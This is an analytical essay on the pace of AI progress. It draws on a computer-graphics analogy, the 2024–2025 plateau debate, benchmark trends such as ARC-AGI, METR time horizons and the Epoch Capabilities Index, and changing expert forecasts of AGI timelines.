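The SIGGRAPH argument depends on the fact that people find it hard to notice what is missing without something to compare it with. This also applies to AI, perhaps more strongly. The SIGGRAPH audience had seen real hair every day and still did not notice that the hair in the films was wrong, and people have much less experience of what a machine with general intelligence would be like.

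People also underrate progress. Some engineers who use AI every day get more annoyed by the remaining flaws as the models improve, because they now expect more. Focusing on those flaws can make them underrate both past and future progress. Carlini's failed prediction was also too pessimistic. The difficulty of seeing what is missing is a reason to distrust confident estimates in either direction.

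Even if the engineer at SIGGRAPH is right that more remains to be done than people think, progress could still be fast. In the recollection, each year's films supplied what the previous year's had lacked. But this is one person's memory of a show that selected the best new work, so it is weak evidence of how fast ordinary graphics improved.

### One-off changes and rising costs

AI has also had changes like the move from flat pictures to polygons. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives the example of following instructions. The original GPT-3 could barely do this, but InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 could, and they led to ChatGPT. Later models follow instructions better, but the ability is no longer new. Obsolete argues that each such change leaves less unexplored territory, and that what remains is "almost by definition" less transformative. That claim is too strong because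 it assumes that the most important abilities come first. A model that could run a laboratory by itself would probably change more than one that could follow instructions.

Some of the resources behind AI's rise were also available only once. Breunig (2024), in *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed*, pointed out that developers had already used the internet, the largest general dataset, and had nothing comparable to replace it. Fifteen days later OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning. One source of progress had perhaps run low, but developers had found another. Carlini raised the possibility that reinforcement learning was also a one-off trick, and that each new trick would be harder to find. The history of graphics cannot show whether this is true, because the number of inventions left in one field has no bearing on the number left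 in another.

AI resembles graphics more closely in its rising costs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an older example in which increasing the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million cut the share of AI-written programs that failed from about 35% to about 25%. If every tenfold increase in spending cut failures in the same proportion, halving the failure rate would take more than a hundred times the budget. Halving the noise in path tracing takes only four times the computation. The example assumes that developers only buy more computing power, but in practice they also improve their methods.

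According to Carlini, the most expensive training run of 2019, for GPT-2, cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest runs five years later cost tens of millions. The August 2025 article *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* quotes Altman as seeing "orders of magnitude more gains" ahead, but also as saying that OpenAI would have to invest in computing "at an eye-watering rate".

AI developers can bear higher costs than game studios because they have more ways to recover them. A studio that pays artists to make scenery for one game has to earn the money back from that game's buyers, while a developer can train one model and sell its use to every industry. This works only while customers or investors think the next model is worth paying for. Carlini compares this dependence on continued funding with the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose from 0.1% in 1958 to about 4%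 in 1965, then halved by 1970 and never recovered. Nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. To extrapolate correctly from the 1960s, a forecaster would have had to predict changes in public spending as well as in rocketry.

### Does the technology help to build its successor?

More realistic games increased demand for chips but did not help engineers design faster ones. Push to Talk quotes Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang describing video games as a "flywheel", because their large sales paid for research into hard computing problems. This feedback depended on players wanting the next graphics card, so it would have weakened as they saw less reason to upgrade.

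AI has the same commercial feedback loop and also a technical one, because models can help build their successors by writing code or producing training data. Carlini's example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its developers gave hard problems to an existing model, DeepSeek V3, and trained it to do more of whatever had led to correct answers.

The clearest difference between AI and graphics is that AI models can help build their successors, but this feedback does not guarantee acceleration. Carlini points out that chipmaking has similar feedback, since engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. Yet for decades the doubling time stayed roughly constant, presumably because each generation was also harder to make than the last. AI progress will accelerate only if the help that models give grows faster than the difficulty of improving them.

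Breunig credits the graphics industry with funding the processors that later let developers train AI models on huge datasets. The same kind of chip thus made large gains in AI possible while bringing smaller and smaller visible gains in games. A plateau in one use of computing power is therefore weak evidence of a plateau in another.

### How small errors add up

A simple reliability calculation illustrates the difference between chat and longer work. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ.

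| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 6,931 |

Models with success rates of 99% and 99.9% are hard to tell apart from a single answer. Someone who asks ten questions a day would see a mistake about every ten days with the first and every hundred days with the second. In a task that requires 100 correct steps in a row, the first model usually fails and the second usually succeeds.

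*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula behind the last column, ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the success rate per step. From one row to the next, that rate rises by 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09, while the length of task that a model can complete grows about tenfold each time. Progress can therefore appear to slow on a benchmark of short tasks while the length of task that models can complete is growing exponentially.

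Gains still shrink on tasks of any fixed length. A model that completes 99% of 100-step tasks can improve by only one percentage point. People will keep seeing large improvements only if they give models longer tasks. Television viewers could likewise see more detail by sitting closer to the screen, but few want to. Employers, however, have plenty of work that takes days or months.

Real models can do better or worse than these assumptions imply. A model with a success rate of 99% per step reaches 99.9% if it finds and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes. But mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then supplied one word at a time and asked for a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best of the small open models they tested on this task, was almost perfect on the first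 step, but its success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% per step, it would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far.

Models made more errors of their own when the record of their earlier answers contained planted errors, and larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models did not have the problem. In a separate test, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, while Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, but the fivefold difference shows how much two leading models can differ on long tasks.

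*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' reliability improved only slightly even as their success rates rose. The study tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks. It measured reliability by whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, copes with small changes such as a reworded request, and can tell when it is likely to fail.

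These results are compatible with the table, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure reliability separately from success. On their measure of consistent outcomes, an agent that always fails a task gets the maximum score, and one that succeeds half the time gets zero. An agent can therefore become more useful while becoming less consistent. But the results show that a higher average score is not enough for an employer to leave an agent unsupervised.

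Rare failures are also easy to overlook in a demonstration. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes a 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used self-driving cars to explain why optimists working on a technology underestimate how long it will take. A car that makes one serious error in a thousand trips will probably complete a test drive without one. The SIGGRAPH films similarly looked finished to people who had no way of seeing what was wrong.

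### Mechanisms to look for, but no dates

The history of graphics can help researchers decide what to measure in AI. For example, they could show people unlabelled pairs of results from an old and a new model, first for everyday questions and then for work that takes days. If people could not tell the models apart on the questions but clearly preferred the new one on the longer work, the questions or the judges would explain the apparent plateau. If the new model won on neither, progress in capability might be slowing. A longer series of models that cost more but made no new kinds of work possible would be further evidence that AI was following the same pattern as graphics.

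But the history of graphics is no basis for predicting the speed or timing of AI progress. A forecast would require knowing which year in that history corresponds to AI today. Choosing 1996 implies years of dramatic change, while choosing 2004 implies a plateau, so the choice already assumes the answer. The SIGGRAPH recollection and the levelling-off argument lead to different conclusions because the first draws on a period of rapid progress and the second on a slower one.

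The size of the steps between AI models does not show whether progress is steady, accelerating or stagnating, because it also depends on how often developers release models. At a constant pace of progress, a company that releases four models a year will have smaller steps between them than one that releases a model every two years. Epoch AI avoided part of this problem by comparing whole generations, and found large benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But it used the benchmarks that mattered in each period, so the comparison does not show which gain was larger.

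Analogies that lead to the opposite conclusion are also easy to find. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that in September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compared talk of an AI slowdown with the early weeks of COVID-19, when many commentators ignored a clear exponential trend. Epidemics grow exponentially because each infected person infects others, and slow down when there are fewer people left to infect. Epidemiologists can measure both effects and use them to estimate how fast an outbreak will spread and when it will peak. A forecast for AI needs similar measurements of AI itself, which neither graphics nor epidemics can provide.

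## Why did AI seem to stall in 2024 and 2025, and what followed?

Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, many journalists and some researchers concluded from a run of disappointing releases that AI progress was stalling. Later models make it possible to check that conclusion, so the period is a good test of how well people can judge the pace of AI from their impressions of new models.

### The claims of a plateau

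Talk of AI hitting a wall began with reports from inside the laboratories. In November 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) reported for Reuters that leading developers had faced delays and disappointing results in trying to surpass GPT-4. Sutskever, an early advocate of building ever larger models, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. The article also reported that developers had used up the easily accessible data and that power shortages had held up training. The same month, The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

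Sutskever was talking about one method, not AI as a whole. The Reuters article also reported that developers were instead starting to give models more inference compute, as OpenAI had done with its reasoning model o1. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large model without the new reasoning training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports widespread disappointment with it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

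GPT-5 followed in August, and the reaction was harsher because people had waited more than two years for it. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". More than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. In a public radio interview carried by NSPR (2025), the presenter read out an introduction that ChatGPT had written, in which experts were asking "have we hit a ceiling?"

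The computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest case for a plateau in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), an essay for The New Yorker. He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved at almost everything because OpenAI had scaled up pretraining, and that when this became less effective, companies began to refine their existing models, which brought narrower gains. He also questioned reasoning models, citing Apple researchers who had found that the models' success rate fell to zero once puzzles passed a modest level of complexity. If the sceptics were right, Newport wrote, AI would make "steady but gradual advances", which would transform programming and academia but perhaps not the job market as a whole. One of those sceptics, the technology analyst Ed Zitron, expected generative AI to be a $50 billion market, while Marcus thought it might reach $100 billion.

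The disappointment soon spread to Washington. Obsolete reports that two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

### Why the steps looked small

Some of the evidence for a slowdown came from benchmarks that could no longer show large gains. Alex Wilkins had written in New Scientist that, on many benchmarks, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which ones, Wilkins named two, including MMLU. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 scored only a few points more. Even a perfect model could have gained only 14 points over GPT-4.

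The other benchmark was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, on which GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. The second gain is much smaller in percentage points, but GPT-4 failed a third as many problems as GPT-3, while GPT-5 failed a fifth as many as GPT-4. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder programming test where scores had more room to rise, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

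Harder tests can overstate progress. Epoch AI compared the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on benchmarks that the older model in each pair had struggled with, which almost guarantees a large gain for the newer one. Time horizons allow a better comparison because they put all three models on one scale. METR estimated that GPT-3 could complete tasks that take a skilled person nine seconds. The figure was about five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The table combines Epoch AI's ratios with the time between releases.

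| Step | Growth in time horizon | Time between releases | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | 34 months | 6.6 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 29 months | 6.2 months |

The step to GPT-5 was smaller, but it also took five months less, so the pace was about the same. METR's range for GPT-5 runs from 1 to 4.5 hours, which would put the doubling time anywhere from about five months to more than eight. The figures are too rough to show that the pace rose, but they don't support the claim that progress had stalled either.

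This result was predictable. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5* (2025), had extended the existing trend to predict a time horizon of 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% chance of it falling between 1.4 and 4.4 hours. He found GPT-5 unexciting to use and exactly on trend.

The timing of releases made the step to GPT-4 feel larger than it was, and the step to GPT-5 feel smaller. ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5, which was already nearly a year behind the best that OpenAI could build. Less than four months later, its users got GPT-4, and the time horizon of the model they were using rose about eightfold, from 36 seconds to five minutes. By 2025, developers were releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them, so people compared GPT-5 with rivals that were a few months old, not with the GPT-4 of March 2023. Wildeford repeats rumours that OpenAI had considered giving the name GPT-5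 to an earlier model (o1, o3 or GPT-4.5), and he thinks o1 deserved it most.

The name also led people to expect a much larger model. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Josh You told Transformer that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute than it had for GPT-4.5 and relied on reasoning. Disappointment with GPT-5 was therefore no evidence about what a much larger pretraining run would achieve. GPT-4.5 was better evidence, but it mainly showed that developers could get more from their chips in other ways.

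Many users also had little chance to notice the improvement. Wildeford estimated that 98% of ChatGPT users used the free version, and believed it lacked extended reasoning. Even users with extended reasoning saw little difference if they asked only short questions. Wildeford compared people who vote on anonymous pairs of chatbot answers to drinkers who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one.

This explanation is incomplete, because some experts who set hard problems were also unimpressed. The mathematician Daniel Litt did not find GPT-5 noticeably better for mathematical work. A specialist who commented on Newport's summary of the essay, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, had been using older models because their employer allowed nothing else. After another reader recommended GPT-5 with extended reasoning, the specialist tried it on a problem from work and got a confidently worded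 wrong answer with invented references.

### Coding agents and the models of 2026

Three months after GPT-5's release, many programmers reported a sudden improvement in AI coding tools. The developer Simon Willison (2026) dates it to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI was updating its coding models. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, converted a large, awkward data set in his spare time and estimated that his firm would once have charged $350,000 for the job.

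These are also impressions, mostly from people who enjoy new technology. Max Woolf's report is stronger evidence because Woolf is a programmer who had been sceptical of coding agents. Woolf tried to make the new models fail by giving them complex jobs that would have taken months by hand, but they kept completing the jobs correctly.

In August many people saw stagnation, although time horizons kept growing. When they saw a leap in November, scores on the usual coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, barely moved. OpenAI reported 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, against 77.2% for the previous leader, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Willison attributes the leap to a small improvement that took the models across "an invisible capability line", beyond which many harder problems became solvable. A steady rise in reliability could have that effect, since people start to hand over whole jobs only when an agent usually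 finishes them.

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmarks measure what followed more clearly, because they use puzzles that models have not seen before. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 no system scored above 3%, and that scores below 5% are mostly noise. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on this test in the foundation's annual contest, where programs must run offline, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

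In March 2026 the foundation launched a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, made up of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation scores each level a model completes by comparing the model's number of actions with a human baseline, so wasted moves lower the score. It then averages the level scores within each game, and the game scores across the whole test. Humans could solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1%.

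ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories to fit its context window. These changes can affect the score as much as a new model would. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that switching on these two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With them on, it solved all six levels of a game in which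 no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The rise from under 1% in March to 100% in November therefore reflects both better models and a better setup. On the standard setup alone, scores still rose from almost zero to 70.3% in eight months. On the adapted setup, the test was already saturated in September, so the 100% score is almost useless for measuring how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6 Astra.

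GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were finding faults in the new model within days. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) had accepted in September that GPT-6 Astra looked like a genuine advance, but he expected it to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world.

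### How the predictions in *A Bear Case* turned out

In March 2025, between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* on the discussion forum LessWrong. It is a better test of the plateau view than most commentary because Ruthenis made specific predictions and named a result that would cast doubt on them. Ruthenis expected progress to continue but to show up less and less in general intelligence and usefulness, and predicted that no known method would lead to AGI.

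| Prediction in March 2025 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI will give the name GPT-5 to a combination of its existing models | Largely right |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements | Wrong about GPT-6 |
| Reinforcement learning will help little where answers are hard to check | Mostly right in 2025, disputed since |
| Agents will keep breaking down on complex software | Wrong from late 2025 |
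| AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Right, but about nine months early |
| Longer reasoning will not solve mathematics | Wrong about many famous problems |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading | Wrong in mathematics |
| AI will replace surprisingly few workers | Right so far |
| Language models will not lead to AGI | Undecided |

Ruthenis correctly predicted the design of GPT-5, which Wildeford described as "essentially two models glued together", one for quick answers and one for reasoning, with a program that chose between them. Ruthenis also expected it to be an even smaller advance than GPT-4.5, which matches its reception but not the 25-fold growth in time horizon since GPT-4. Ruthenis objected to such figures because METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. This is a fair criticism of the level of the time horizon, but it became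 a weaker argument against the trend once programmers were giving agents their own untidy projects.

The prediction about reinforcement learning held up well at first. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, says that reasoning models became much better at mathematics and coding during 2025 but could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. Wiblin attributed agents' later improvement to Anthropic training them on that kind of work. ARC-AGI-3 provides evidence against this pattern, since its games are new to the models. But a program can check whether a player has won, so the test doesn't show how models perform on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

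The bear case went most wrong on mathematics. Ruthenis expected AI to beat FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with known answers, sooner than it did. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives top scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But Ruthenis did not expect this to lead to important discoveries. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions worth $1 million each. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Ruthenis had written that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of the predictions might no longer hold. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has come close enough to weaken the predictions that are still undecided.

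Many people besides sceptics failed to predict this. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd, who expected fast progress, had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

The economic forecasts had mixed results. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, twice Zitron's figure for the whole market and at the top of Marcus's range. But Todd finds no large effect on employment or economic output so far, as Newport, Ruthenis and most other forecasters predicted.

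### How expert timelines swung

Timelines, as people in the field call forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, moved in both directions over the same period. They shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI presented o1 and o3. Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought it was probably three to five years away. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were more cautious, and at the start of that year they predicted strong AGI in July 2031.

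A year later it was November 2033. Wiblin gives several reasons for the change. Models' skill at mathematics and coding had not carried over to messier work, and Ord's analysis suggested that much of the gain had come from increases in inference compute that developers could not repeat. The gap between models' performance in demonstrations and their usefulness at work was also growing, and they still did not learn on the job as people do.

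These were better reasons for the swing than a dull product launch, but test scores gave little cause for it. Wiblin cites a study of relatively optimistic forecasters who predicted, at the start of 2025, how well AI would do on various tests that year. On average, their predictions were about right. They underestimated revenue, expecting the leading companies to reach an annualised $16 billion by the end of the year, when the actual figure was $30 billion.

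Timelines then shortened again. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put his median date for full automation of coding in late 2029. By April 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly closer in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

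The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who in 2025 had stressed how slowly models were becoming useful, now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain.

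These dates do not form a single series, because strong AGI, automated coding and a superhuman researcher are different milestones, and the forecasts come from different people. *AI 2027* was written by people who have long expected faster progress than most. The direction of each change is more informative than the gap between any two dates.

Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress, including AI researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Todd's own early forecasts were too low mainly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. They often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which continued.

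## Do tests of AI capability show a change of pace?

The faster trend that forecasters were slow to trust appears mainly in two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both combine many test results into one number per model, and both began to rise faster in 2024. To judge whether AI itself sped up, readers need to know how Epoch AI and METR calculate these numbers.

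### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

The ECI borrows from item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. They estimate the ability of every pupil and the difficulty of every question at the same time, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A common formula for the chance of a right answer is:

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

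Here θ is the pupil's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The sigmoid σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero, so a pupil whose ability matches the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability.

Epoch AI applies this formula to whole benchmarks, using the model's capability as θ and the benchmark's difficulty as b. The result is the model's expected score. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep curve, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

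Suppose two benchmarks both have a = 1, an easy one with a difficulty of 1 and a hard one with a difficulty of 3.

| Model | Capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 73% | No result |
| B | 3 | 88% | 50% |
| C | 4 | No result | 73% |

Models A and C have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared through B. B's score on the easy benchmark puts it one unit of capability above A, and C's score on the hard benchmark puts it one unit above B, so C is two units above A. C would have scored 95% on the easy benchmark, only 7 points more than B, while B scored 15 points more than A. The formula corrects for this saturation by counting each step as one unit.

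Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or discriminations in advance, so a program adjusts all of them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, Epoch AI used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the scale and flattening the curves to match. Epoch AI therefore has to choose two fixed points, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

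The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the trend over time is a finding, not an assumption. The main drawback is that one number cannot show where a model is strong or weak. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than the formula predicted and worse on one that uses images, while Google's did the reverse. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but trails it in software engineering by 164 to 167.

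### Timing people to measure models

METR's scale rates tasks by human working time. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, and a program checks the result of each one. Typically about four skilled people attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the times were unusable, so METR uses an expert's figure instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

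Each model then attempts each task six times. METR looks for the curve that best relates the model's chance of success, p, to the time t that the task takes a person:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and it falls by β each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, which is 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, a model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a time horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes.

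| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 86% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8.5 hours | 23% |
| 34 hours | 8% |

This model is far from reliable on tasks that take a person two hours, but it sometimes completes tasks that take several days. If an employer wants it to succeed four times out of five, the longest suitable task is one that takes a person about 26 minutes.

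The curve averages over very different tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian examined how good a guide the time horizon is. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for models by the same amount. When they dropped this assumption, they found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for models than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rose fairly evenly with length outside that range. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both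 are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon of four or five minutes was inside the flat range, and GPT-5's was well beyond it, so some of the growth between them required less improvement than METR's formula implies.

### Epoch AI's search for a change of pace

A flexible curve will usually fit past data better than a straight line, even if its bend doesn't reflect a real change of pace. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted models that were not yet in the data.

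The study covered four metrics. The first was the ECI, and the second was METR's time horizon. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. The third was an index of mathematical ability, calculated by applying the item response formula to individual questions from several benchmarks and competitions. The fourth was a similar index for WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

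Epoch AI compared eight curves for each metric. In the table, y is the metric, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Differs between reasoning models and others |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one bend | Changes at most once, on a date chosen from the data |
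| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

The method is called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI began with models released up to June 2024, fitted all eight curves to their scores, and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of models released in the following months. It then added the next model and repeated the process until the end of the data. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over six months, a period long enough for a real forecast and short enough to allow many repetitions.

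Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four metrics: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. On the fourth metric, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, so Epoch AI found no acceleration.

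Epoch AI also checked whether the frequency of releases affected its results. If developers begin to release a model every month instead of every six months, the record may seem to rise faster only because it has more points. To remove this effect, Epoch AI made a version of the data that filled in the days between record-setting models with a straight line, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

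The study is better evidence that progress sped up than of how it sped up. On each of the three metrics, several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the reasoning split. The pace rose once and has been steady since if the split is right, but is still rising if the exponential curve is right. The cross-validation was also not a true forecast, because Epoch AI chose the curves after it knew how important reasoning models had become.

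### The trends up to late 2026

Epoch AI later repeated the ECI analysis with scores from 1 September 2026. It found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. When o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was already nearly five points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

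Earlier reports by Epoch AI gave rates of about 15 and 8, rather than 14 and 6. The new analysis left out models from before 2023, which the earlier reports had included, and this probably explains most of the drop from 8 to 6. A version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 scores 113 and the first GPT-4 scores 126, so starting the trend at GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 adds a steep climb. The drop from 15 to 14 is small enough to come from newer models and re-estimated scores. The revisions raise the apparent acceleration from about 1.9-fold to 2.3-fold, mainly because the slower trend now starts later.

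The ECI shows no further acceleration since then. The record rose at a rate of 14.8 points a year in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is also almost exactly the trend line's value for September 2026. Anthropic may be an exception. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR saw a further acceleration in the company's results on its own index.

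METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates for recent models have been shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. After METR moved to its larger set of tasks, *METR time horizons now 10x year* put it at about 3.5 months since 2024. Most estimates for this period are between 3.5 and 4 months, about half the seven-month estimate for the period since 2019.

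### When the tasks run out

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks, and the best models began to fail too few. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, 31 of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, about one in seven, take people eight hours or more. When a model solves most of the shorter tasks, its time horizon depends on these few long ones, and many of their human times were estimated rather than measured.

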